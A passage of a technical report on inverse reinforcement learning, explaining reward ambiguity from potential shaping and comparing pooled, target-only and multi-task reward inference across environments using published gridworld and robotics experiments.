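# Recovering a reward function from few demonstrations across several environments: when off-target demonstrations help

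## The problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from recordings of what they do. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a number, chosen so that the recorded behaviour earns a high total. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching a controller could reveal the cost it minimises, and to economists of the 1970s who inferred preferences from choices.

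Suppose an engineer wants a robot to grasp a new kind of container. She has one recording of a person doing it and a thousand recordings of people grasping other containers. One recording is usually too little to infer a reward from. Whether the other thousand help depends on what the old containers have in common with the new one. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a small version of this case on a simulated map, with 1 to 100 recordings of the target behaviour and 1,000 of each of two related behaviours.

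Designers use demonstrations because they often cannot specify the reward directly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives robotic manipulation and language model alignment as examples. A capable AI system with a slightly wrong reward will pursue the wrong goal effectively, so learning the reward from people is one way to give a system the goals they intend. This works only if the learned reward still describes those goals in situations that nobody demonstrated. For this reason, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) presents its results partly as a contribution to AI safety.

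### Environments, tasks and experts

The standard model of someone acting step by step in an uncertain world is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a distribution over starting states. Its dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the payoff of each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later payoffs count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the policy is its expected discounted reward:

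$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm receives the reward function and searches for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for the reward function, given an expert's trajectories and the rest of the decision process.

In this report, an environment consists of states, actions, dynamics, starting states and the reward that the expert pursues there. The reward alone defines the task. The target environment is the one in which the recovered reward must produce good behaviour. An off-target demonstration is an expert trajectory from an environment whose reward, dynamics or both differ from those of the target environment.

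Papers differ in what they mean by "environment". Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for a Markov decision process without its reward, so two people with different aims in the same maze share an environment. Gleave and Habryka's three environments have the same map and dynamics and differ only in reward. Advice to collect data from "several environments" therefore means opposite things in the two papers.

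### The soft-optimal expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how an expert turns a reward into actions. An expert who always takes a best action is the obvious model, and it copes badly with people: after one slip, no sensible reward may explain the trajectory at all. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart introduced, assumes an expert who maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the causal entropy, the summed unpredictability of each choice given what the expert knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the policy of such an expert:

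$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing in the same manner, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, close to the largest $Q$ when one action's $Q$ is much larger than the others. To solve the equations, a program starts with a guess for $V$, applies the first two lines repeatedly until the values settle, and computes the policy from the third.

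The soft-optimal expert takes better actions with exponentially higher probability, and no action has probability zero. If two actions differ by 1 in $Q$, the expert takes the better one about 2.7 times as often; if they differ by 3, about 20 times as often. Mistakes that lose little value are therefore common, while those that lose a lot are rare. Many formulations include a temperature $\lambda$ that divides $Q$ and $V$ in the exponent. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the expert becomes strictly optimal.

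The model of the expert is a hypothesis about how people behave, but it is also chosen for convenience. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that human demonstrators are rarely either strictly optimal or noisily rational, so in practice the learner often has the wrong model.

### Fitting a reward by matching feature counts

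Let the reward be linear in features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. The vector $\phi$ lists properties of a step, such as whether a robot stands on grass, and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is the value that makes the expert's trajectories most probable.

The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of $Q - V$ over its steps, plus terms for the dynamics that do not involve $\theta$. (With $\gamma$ below 1, Gleave and Toyer also discount the later steps.) Substituting the definition of $Q$ turns each step into a reward, plus the expected discounted $V$ of the next state, minus the $V$ of the current one. On average over the expert's trajectories the $V$ terms of neighbouring steps cancel, and only the first survives:

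$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}} \sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\, V_\theta(s_0) + \text{constant}$$

The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Unrolled over time, the derivative of $V_\theta(s_0)$ is therefore the discounted total of each feature that the soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$ collects, and the gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the policy's:

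$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}} \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta} \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)$$

If the expert averages 4 discounted steps on grass and the current policy averages 6, the gradient for the grass weight is $-2$, so the next update lowers that weight. The program then solves for the new policy and compares the counts again. When the counts match for every feature, the policy and the expert have the same average discounted reward under every reward function that is linear in these features, including the true one.

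The cancellation in this derivation holds on average. When the dynamics are random, the states that follow the expert's actions in a small sample may be more valuable than the dynamics predict, and then the $V$ terms leave a remainder. This remainder should be small with a thousand trajectories but may not be with one or two. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that matching feature counts and maximising likelihood give the same answer on finite data when the dynamics are deterministic. Under random dynamics the answers can differ. Feature matching remains a convex problem, so any local minimum is also global, while the likelihood problem is not convex in general.

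### Why one environment leaves the reward ambiguous

Many reward functions are consistent with an expert's policy in one environment, even when that policy is known perfectly. For example, if the expert is strictly optimal, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every trajectory, because all actions are equally good. The soft model rules out zero reward in most cases. Under that model, an expert with zero reward chooses actions uniformly at random, so any steady preference in the data is evidence against zero reward.

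In both models, adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the policy unchanged if the process never ends, because it adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every $Q$ and every $V$ and so does not change $Q - V$, which determines the policy. Rescaling the reward also leaves a strictly optimal expert's behaviour unchanged. It does change how consistently a soft-optimal expert picks the best actions, so a learner can infer the scale from the data only if it already knows the temperature. Amin and Singh treat constants and scale as a choice of units. For example, state rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this ambiguity representational and argue that it is not a concern.

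Potential shaping is more serious. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, and Skalse and colleagues use it as a building block of their theory. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The expert gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on the next step. These amounts are equal after discounting, so over a whole trajectory they cancel, leaving only the term for the starting state, which the expert's choices do not affect. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in every state.

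Two states are enough to show the effect. An expert is in room A or room B, and at each step she presses button x to stay or button y to move to the other room. Her reward is 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A. We set $\gamma = 0.5$ and shape the reward with $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 2$.

| Room and button | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
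| A, x | A | 0 | 0 |
| A, y | B | 0 | 1 |
| B, x | B | 1 | 0 |
| B, y | A | 1 | −1 |

In the true column, the expert gets a reward for being in B. In the shaped column, she gets a reward for pressing y in A and a penalty for pressing y in B. Solving the soft-optimal equations gives the same policy for both columns. In either room, she has a 0.62 probability of pressing the button that puts her in B next.

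Cao and colleagues prove how far this goes. Take any soft-optimal policy and any function $v$ on the states. Exactly one reward produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The policy therefore does not constrain the value function, which leaves one free number per state. Counting gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. On a map of 81 cells with four actions, the policy supplies 243 independent probabilities, while the reward has 324 unknown entries. Restricting the reward to a short list of features removes much of this freedom, because few potentials are compatible with those features, but the restriction is an assumption.

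This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to imitate the expert in the same rooms, but it does once the dynamics change. If the buttons are rewired so that x moves the expert and y leaves her in place, the best policy under the true reward still goes to B and stays there. Under the reward in the shaped column, the best policy stays in A and presses y forever, collecting 1 each time, because the learner attached that reward to pressing y instead of to arriving in B.

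A learner could try to avoid this by assigning rewards to full transitions, including the next state. Shaping in that form leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. But the expert never moved from A to B by pressing x, so her behaviour does not determine the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the expert perfectly under the old dynamics can take arbitrary expected values at every state and action where the new dynamics differ.

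Demonstrations also reveal little about the reward in states the expert never visits. A soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action, so with unlimited data only the states that no sequence of actions can reach stay unknown. A strictly optimal expert always keeps to her best routes, so more data doesn't help in the same way: even a thousand recordings of a driver who never leaves the road contain little information about how bad the ditch is.

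### Ambiguity and sampling error

A learner with one trajectory has a second problem, which is easy to confuse with the ambiguity. It has only a few samples from the expert's policy. In the two-room example, ten visits to A give an estimate of the 0.62 probability with a standard error of about 0.15, and a thousand visits reduce the error to about 0.015. A million visits would make the estimate nearly exact, but the data would still fit the true and shaped columns of the table equally well.

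Cao and colleagues accordingly treat estimating the policy and inferring the reward from it as separate problems. For a reward that is linear in features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared sampling error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories, so ten times the data cuts the typical error by a factor of about three. They also prove that no method improves on this rate when the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct. Their error measure excludes changes to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour unchanged, so the guarantee does not cover the ambiguity among such rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same separation by using a least-squares criterion to choose one reward among those related by shaping, then bounding the error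 in estimating it.

This distinction matters when deciding what data to gather. More trajectories from the same environment reduce sampling error but don't remove the ambiguity. That requires either an assumption about the reward or a different kind of data, which Amin and Singh proposed in 2016 could be the same expert's behaviour under different dynamics.

### What an off-target demonstration shares with the target

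The usefulness of an off-target demonstration depends first on whether its expert pursued the target's reward.

| What differs from the target | Example | What the demonstration offers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Another person cooking in the same kitchen | A prior over the target's reward |
| Dynamics | The same driver with the same aims, on ice | Further constraints on the target's reward |
| Reward and dynamics | Another driver, on ice | A prior, once the learner has allowed for the ice |

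A demonstration from a task whose reward differs from the target's is informative about the target only if we assume that the tasks resemble one another. We can't infer one cook's liking for salt from another's unless cooks tend to have similar tastes. No amount of such data can determine the target's reward by itself, but it can narrow the range of plausible rewards enough for one or two target trajectories to identify the right one.

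When two environments share a reward but differ in dynamics, demonstrations from both constrain the same unknown reward. In the rewired rooms, an expert with the true reward who is in A presses x, the button that now leads to B, with probability 0.62. Under the shaped reward, that probability would be 0.18. The two rewards gave identical predictions in the first environment, but here a few dozen button presses will usually tell them apart. In this example, the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant added to every entry. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition on the dynamics that determines when this happens in general.

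It is often hard to check whether two experts share a reward. Gleave and Habryka remark that people doing nominally the same task bring their own preferences and styles to it, so data that seems to differ only in dynamics may also differ in reward.

In zero-shot transfer, the learner infers the target's reward from off-target demonstrations alone. In few-shot transfer, it also has a few trajectories from the target. Joint training, or pooling, fits one reward to the demonstrations from all environments, which makes sense if the environments share a reward. Multi-task inference fits a separate reward for each task but links the rewards, for example by penalising each for differing from their average. Negative transfer occurs when using off-target demonstrations gives a worse result than the learner would have reached without them.

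"Worse" needs a measure, and the distance between two lists of reward numbers is a poor one, since shaping can change every number and no behaviour. Suboptimality is the true value lost by acting on the recovered reward $\hat r$ in a given environment:

$$\text{suboptimality}(\hat r) = G(\pi^{*}_{r}) - G(\pi^{*}_{\hat r})$$

Here $\pi^{*}_{r}$ is the best policy for the true reward $r$, and $\pi^{*}_{\hat r}$ is the best policy for the recovered reward $\hat r$. Both returns use the true reward and that environment's dynamics. In the original rooms, the shaped reward has suboptimality 0. In the rewired rooms, starting from A, the best policy earns $0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$, while the policy that stays in A and keeps pressing y earns 0, so the same recovered reward has suboptimality 1.

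## Demonstrations of other tasks: pooled and multi-task inference compared

A learner that also has demonstrations of tasks with different rewards from the target's can ignore them, pool them with the target's trajectories, or use multi-task inference. Gleave and Habryka compared these choices on their simulated map. Their tasks differ only in reward, which makes it easy to see why each method succeeds or fails.

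### The map and the tasks

The map is a 9-by-9 grid. Some cells are walls, and each of the others contains dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. At every step the agent picks a direction. It moves that way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

Gleave and Habryka defined three rewards on this map that give the same weights to dirt, grass and lava but different weights to the metals. Reward A gives a positive weight to silver and zero to gold, reward B gives a positive weight to gold and zero to silver, and reward A+B gives positive weights to both.

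Gleave and Habryka used programs as experts. For each reward, they solved the soft-optimal equations and sampled trajectories from the resulting policy. The learner assumes exactly this kind of expert, so its model of the demonstrator is correct, which would rarely be true with people. It is also given the dynamics and the task each trajectory belongs to.

Each task serves as the target in turn. The learner receives between 1 and 100 trajectories from the target task and 1,000 from each of the other two. Gleave and Habryka also tried the zero-shot case, with no target trajectories, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

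They made the problem harder by hiding the contents of the cells from the learner. If it knew which cells held gold, it would have only five weights to estimate, one for each type of cell. Instead, it has to estimate a separate reward for each of the 81 cells, and what it infers about one gold cell does not carry over to another. These rewards are useless on a different map, so the results apply only to new tasks on a familiar map.

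The score is the true return of the best policy for the recovered reward, so lower suboptimality means a higher score. Since the dynamics never change, a recovered reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore measures how well a learner performs with few trajectories, not how well it resolves the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data.

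### How each method fits the reward

Target-only inference matches feature counts using only the target's trajectories. When each cell has its own reward, these counts are the discounted visit counts for each cell. The learner raises the reward of cells that the expert visits more than the current policy does, and lowers the reward of cells that she visits less, until the counts match.

In a single trajectory, the expert never visits most of the map, so the learner cannot tell whether the expert avoided a cell because it held lava or had no reason to go there.

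Pooled inference does the same with the trajectories from all three tasks in one dataset. The soft-optimal policy for the resulting reward matches the average visits across all the experts.

Multi-task inference gives each task $i$ its own weights $\theta_i$ and adds a penalty for straying from the mean $\bar\theta$ of all the tasks' weights. For each task, the learner maximises

$$J_i(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log P_{\theta_i}\big(\tau_i^{(j)}\big) \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

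Here $N_i$ is the number of trajectories for task $i$, $\tau_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of them, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Treating the mean as fixed during each update, the gradient is the familiar difference in feature counts with one more term:

$$\nabla J_i(\theta_i) = \hat F_i - F(\pi_{\theta_i}) - \kappa\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$$

$\hat F_i$ stands for the expert's average discounted feature counts in task $i$, and $F(\pi_{\theta_i})$ for those of the current policy. The procedure is short:

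1. Choose starting weights for every task.
2. Average the current weights over the tasks to get $\bar\theta$.
3. For each task, solve for the soft-optimal policy and compare its counts with the expert's.
4. Move each task's weights by a small step along the gradient above.
5. Recompute the mean and repeat until the weights settle.

Suppose a cell has weight 2 in the target task and the mean weight for that cell is 1. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the value that Gleave and Habryka used, the penalty contributes $-0.1$ to the gradient. The weight stays at 2 only if the expert's discounted visits to the cell exceed the policy's by 0.1. At the solution, the penalty therefore leaves a gap between the two visit counts for each cell, proportional to the distance between the cell's weight and the mean. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior under which each task's weights are normally distributed around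 the mean.

The objective printed in Gleave and Habryka's paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which cannot be what they ran. Maximising it would push the tasks' weights apart, and minimising it would favour rewards that make the demonstrations improbable. The gradient printed just below it has the sign used here. The objective also sums the data term over trajectories, while the gradient averages it. Summing would make the data from a task with a thousand trajectories outweigh the penalty far more than the data from a task with one, whereas averaging makes the penalty pull equally hard on both tasks.

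The penalty matters most where the target has little data. If the target's expert and the current policy both rarely visit a cell, the difference in their visits is close to zero, and the penalty moves the cell's reward towards the mean. Each of dirt, grass and lava has the same reward in all three tasks, so the mean, which is based on 2,000 trajectories, is a good estimate for those cells. The target's own trajectories are then needed mainly to estimate the value of the metals.

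### Results on the grid

Multi-task inference recovered a near-optimal policy in all five seeds after two target trajectories, and in the best seed after one. Target-only inference needed at least 50 target trajectories to find a good policy even in its best seed. With 100, several seeds still produced policies with negative total reward.

The paper's abstract gives a larger difference, with one demonstration compared to "hundreds of demonstrations" for the ordinary method. Gleave and Habryka stopped at 100, so "hundreds" is at most a guess about the seeds that were still failing there. In the best seed of each method, the ordinary method needed 50 demonstrations and the other needed one, which is a large saving.

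Gleave and Habryka's main comparison shows only the best of five seeds for each method. This favours erratic methods, which are more likely to have one lucky run, so it probably makes target-only inference look better than it is. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because they chose the penalty strength after trying several on this same map, whereas target-only inference had no such setting to tune. Someone with two trajectories from a new task could not choose the strength this way.

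Pooling did well when the target was A+B. When the target was A or B, it never earned a positive reward, with any seed or any number of target trajectories. This is negative transfer, because a learner with 50 or 100 trajectories of task A had at least some chance of learning a good policy from those alone, and adding 2,000 trajectories of the other tasks removed that chance.

With no target trajectories, every method failed on A and B, including multi-task inference. The first one or two target trajectories therefore made the whole difference between failure and a near-optimal policy.

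### Why pooling different rewards fails

A simplified version of the three tasks accounts for the pattern. It ignores the terrain and represents each reward as a pair of weights for gold and silver. The numbers below are illustrative, not taken from the experiment.

| Target task | True weights (gold, silver) | Mean of the other two tasks | Ranking of the metals under that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
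| A | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | Gold first, which is wrong |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | Silver first, which is wrong |
| A+B | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Equal, which is right |

When the target has no demonstrations, multi-task inference gives it the mean of the other two tasks' weights. Only the penalty then moves the target's weights, pulling them towards the mean of all three tasks until they equal it. If $w$ is the target's weight for a metal and $u$ and $v$ are the other tasks' weights for it, solving $w = (w+u+v)/3$ gives $w = (u+v)/2$. For target A the result is (1, 0.5), and the best policy for that reward heads for gold, which is worth nothing under A. For target A+B the result is (0.5, 0.5), and a policy that collects either metal does well.

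Pooling fits one reward to all the trajectories instead of averaging the weights, but the result is nearly the same. Suppose that each trajectory is a single choice between gold and silver by a soft-optimal expert. The expert for B chooses gold 73% of the time, the expert for A 27% and the expert for A+B 50%. If the target is A and there is one target trajectory, it is one of 2,001 in the pooled data. About 1,231 of the 2,001 choices are for gold, so the best-fitting single reward is higher for gold than for silver by $\log(0.615/0.385) \approx 0.47$, compared with 0.5 for the mean in the table.

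Adding target trajectories reduces gold's lead slowly. A hundred of them are still less than 5% of the pooled data, and the lead falls only to about 0.40. It disappears when there are 1,000 trajectories of A to balance the 1,000 of B, and beyond that point silver leads. Collecting more trajectories of the other tasks makes the problem worse because it reduces the target's share further. The pooled reward then describes the average expert more accurately, rather than the target expert.

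In multi-task inference, by contrast, the same single trajectory is the only data that enters the likelihood for A's weights. If the weights of B and A+B are held at their true values, $\kappa = 0.1$, and the one recorded expert chooses silver, the solution moves from gold leading by 0.5 to silver leading by about 2.3. This overshoots silver's true lead of 1, but the best policy in this example depends only on which metal ranks higher.

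This depends partly on luck. In the example, an expert for A chooses gold 27% of the time, and a learner that saw only such a choice would become more confident in the wrong ranking. A trajectory on the real grid carries more evidence than one choice because it contains many moves, but similar bad luck may still explain why one trajectory was enough only in the best seed.

The terrain is easier for both methods because all three experts avoid lava to the same degree. Pooling their data therefore gives a better estimate of how bad lava is, and so does pulling each task's reward towards the mean. The methods differ where the tasks' rewards differ. Pooling imposes the same reward on every task, whatever the target's trajectories contain, whereas multi-task inference penalizes departures from the mean but still allows them. If the experts did share a reward, their pooled trajectories would be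 a larger sample of the same behaviour, and this objection to pooling would not apply.

The success on A+B is weak evidence that pooling is safe. Gleave and Habryka explain that an optimal policy for A or for B is already near-optimal for A+B, because someone who values both metals loses little by collecting only one. The reverse is not true, since an expert for A+B is content with gold, which is useless to someone who wants only silver. A developer who had tested pooling only on A+B would have concluded that it was safe, even though it fails on both A and B.

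### Demonstrators with the same goal and different styles

The conflict between experts is obvious in the gold and silver example, but it is harder to notice when all the experts are nominally doing the same task. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, cite an earlier finding about airline pilots who flew a specified flight plan. The pilots' methods varied so much that it was more practical to learn from a single trajectory and discard the rest.

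Chen and colleagues wanted to use the others too. They model the reward that demonstrator style $i$ pursues as a shared task reward plus a reward for the style:

$$R^{(i)} = R^{(0)} + \alpha_i \tilde R^{(i)}$$

Neural networks represent both the shared reward $R^{(0)}$ and the style reward $\tilde R^{(i)}$, and $\alpha_i$ sets the weight of the style reward. A penalty on the size of $\tilde R^{(i)}$ keeps it small, so anything the styles have in common tends to end up in $R^{(0)}$. The structure resembles Gleave and Habryka's, with $R^{(0)}$ in place of the mean. On the grid, the mean helped to recover the target's reward, whereas Chen and colleagues mainly want the shared reward itself, because it describes the goal without any individual's style.

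They tested the method on two simulated control problems. In one, a cart must keep a pole upright, and the true task reward falls as the pole tilts. They trained 20 artificial experts with different styles for this problem, most of which held the pole at different angles. In the other, a one-legged robot moves forward by hopping or crawling. They compared the method with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward network to distinguish an expert's steps from those of a policy learning to imitate that expert. AIRL does not represent an expert's style separately from the task reward.

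| | Chen and colleagues' method | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, pole | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task reward, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Style rewards, pole (mean of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Style rewards, one-legged robot (hop, crawl) | 0.85, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.82 |

The numbers are correlations between the recovered and true rewards over sets of trajectories. The gap in the task reward is much wider for the pole. Each pole style contradicts the task, since an expert who leans the pole to the left behaves as though upright were not quite the goal. Chen and colleagues attribute AIRL's low score to this mixing of style and task, explaining that its reward fitted some styles too closely and then misjudged trajectories in the others. Hopping and crawling both move the robot forward, so confusing style with task distorts the recovered task reward less.

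For the style rewards, Chen and colleagues trained AIRL separately on each style, which makes it a target-only method. Sharing data still helped, but the evidence is weaker here because the difference over the 20 pole styles has a p-value of 0.043 on a one-tailed test and would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level on a two-tailed test.

Chen and colleagues also had ten students guide a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls with push, slice and topspin strokes, both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90% successfully. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 on the successful demonstrations and 1.28 on copies that the researchers had altered so that the return failed. These results show that the method can run on human data, but not that it beats the alternatives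 there, because the researchers had no true reward to compare against and did not run AIRL on the robot.

### When nobody has labelled the tasks

Every multi-task method so far requires labels showing which trajectories belong together. Gleave and Habryka assume a label for each task, and Chen and colleagues assume one for each style. Someone who puts all the recordings in one file without labels is pooling them, even if unintentionally.

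One remedy is to infer the labels as well. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, combine the maximum entropy approach with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that groups data without fixing the number of clusters in advance. Their algorithm clusters the demonstrations and learns a reward for each cluster in a single optimisation. They tested it in simulation on a robot that sorts onions on a processing line, where the expert has several ways of finding and removing blemished ones. It recovered the rewards accurately and improved on earlier multi-task methods.

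Clustering demonstrations avoids the error of pooling them, but it does not necessarily let clusters share information. Gleave and Habryka point out that two earlier clustering methods reduce the problem to separate single-task problems, so a cluster with one trajectory gains nothing from a cluster with a thousand. The cluster with one trajectory would benefit most from shared information, and its trajectory is also the hardest to assign to the right cluster.

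### Other tests, before and since

No one appears to have published a replication of the gridworld experiment. The code is still public in HumanCompatibleAI's *population-irl* repository (2018). Its owners describe the repository as experimental and last updated it in June 2019. Other researchers have tested the same general ideas on different problems.

*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) used a version of the penalty before Gleave and Habryka did. It ties each task's reward to a baseline shared by all of one person's tasks. Li and Burdick reason that people have standing preferences, such as a dislike of steep ground, and change them as little as possible when they set out for a new destination. They generated ten random hilly terrains and gave the agent various destinations on each. The learner had up to 16 tasks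 with 1 to 10 trajectories each, so no task supplied a thousand demonstrations.

Most forms of sharing still made the recovered rewards markedly more accurate than fitting each task alone. This extends the gridworld result by suggesting that data from many tasks, each with few demonstrations, can improve the reward estimates for all of them. Li and Burdick measured accuracy as correlation with the true reward, so it is unclear how much better the resulting policies would have been. They did not try pooling. They also applied the method to recordings of patients with spinal cord injuries, but did not compare it with unshared fitting there.

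The largest recent test is in *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), which used nine simulated tasks, including reaching a goal in a maze, stacking coloured blocks and opening a door with a robot arm. The learner had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each target task and 200 of each related task. It could also practise in the target environment. The gridworld learner did not practise, but it knew the dynamics.

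Liu and Zhang adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) as a pooled baseline. GAIL trains a classifier to separate an expert's steps from the learning policy's, then rewards the policy for steps that look like the expert's. In one version, Liu and Zhang pooled the data by adding the other tasks' demonstrations as further examples of expert behaviour. In a second version, they added them as examples of behaviour to avoid. Neither version was competitive. The second succeeded in 35.9% of attempts on average, against 81.2% for their own method.

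Both versions of GAIL make a mistake that could be predicted from the gold and silver example. In block stacking, the target task is to put the purple block on the blue one, and one of the related tasks is to put it on the green one. Experts in the two tasks grip and lift the block in much the same way but put it in different places. The learner is rewarded for stacking on the wrong block if all the related-task expert's steps count as correct, and penalised for gripping properly if they all count as incorrect.

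Liu and Zhang's classifier instead receives a demonstration along with each step and estimates whether an expert would take that step in the demonstrated task. A step is a positive example when paired with a demonstration of its own task and a negative example when paired with a demonstration of another. The classifier can thus learn from the other tasks how a demonstration relates to correct behaviour, without learning to treat their goals as the target's. When Liu and Zhang left out the other tasks' data, success rates in most environments fell to about the level reached without a classifier.

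Conditioning on the task was not enough by itself. Liu and Zhang's multi-task version of AIRL, which used the same network design and the same pairing of steps with demonstrations, succeeded only 26.1% of the time, less than GAIL. Their full method adds a second reward for returning towards states that the expert visits, and it did best with both parts together, so better use of the other tasks cannot alone explain the 81.2%. The results also vary a good deal between seeds. On the door-locking task, their method averaged 57.6%, with a 95% interval of about 32 points either way, and the best alternative averaged 52.0%.

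In block stacking, performance improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, then levelled off up to eight. In lever pulling, extra tasks made almost no difference. When Liu and Zhang supplied 200 demonstrations of the target task, their method averaged 85% over five tasks and three ordinary methods averaged 70%, a much smaller gap than before. They conclude that their method no longer has a clear advantage with that many demonstrations, because the target's own demonstrations cover most of the situations that arise.

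Liu and Zhang's results are weaker evidence about recovering a reward than the gridworld results. Gleave and Habryka solved for a new policy under each recovered reward and scored that policy, whereas Liu and Zhang train the reward and policy together and score the resulting policy. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that their reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, so their success rates measure how well the robot learned the task, but not whether it has a usable description of the goal. Gleave and Habryka had a similar difficulty when they tried to extend their method from a table of cells to neural networks.

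## How to link the rewards, and how strongly

Gleave and Habryka could tune the strength of the penalty on their map because they knew the true rewards. Someone with a new task doesn't know them and needs another way to choose it. A calculation for a single weight shows much of what the right strength depends on.

### The penalty as a prior

Let $\theta$ be the target's true weight for one feature, and let $m$ be the mean weight in the other tasks, which have enough data to determine $m$ precisely. The target's $n$ trajectories give an unbiased estimate $x$ of $\theta$ with sampling variance $v = \sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of each trajectory.

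Before looking at $x$, the learner assumes that the target's weight comes from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $t$. A small $t$ means that the tasks resemble one another closely. The most probable weight is the value of $\theta$ that maximises

$$-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2v} \;-\; \frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2t}$$

The second term is the mean penalty with strength $1/t$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of the estimate and the mean:

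$$\hat\theta = w\,x + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{t}{t+v}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It reduces the random error in $x$ but adds a bias towards $m$. If $d = \theta - m$ is the true gap between the target and the other tasks, the expected squared error is

$$w^2 v + (1-w)^2 d^2 = \frac{t^2 v + v^2 d^2}{(t+v)^2}$$

Target-only estimation has an expected squared error of $v$. Comparing the two and cancelling terms, shrinkage is better exactly when

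$$d^2 < v + 2t$$

The table shows this calculation for the illustrative values $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $t = 0.5$. The pooled column uses an assumed 2,000 trajectories of the other tasks, which keep the pooled estimate close to $m$.

| True gap $d$ | Target trajectories | Target-only | Pooled | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | about 1 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.08 | about 1 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | about 4 | 3.2 |
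| 2 | 50 | 0.08 | about 4 | 0.136 |

With a gap of 1, shrinkage removes most of the error at one trajectory and almost none at fifty. It never increases the error, because $d^2$ is no larger than $2t$. With a gap of 2, shrinkage helps only when $v$ is above 3, which is true only at one trajectory. At two trajectories, the shrunk estimate has an error of 2.6, compared with 2 for target-only estimation.

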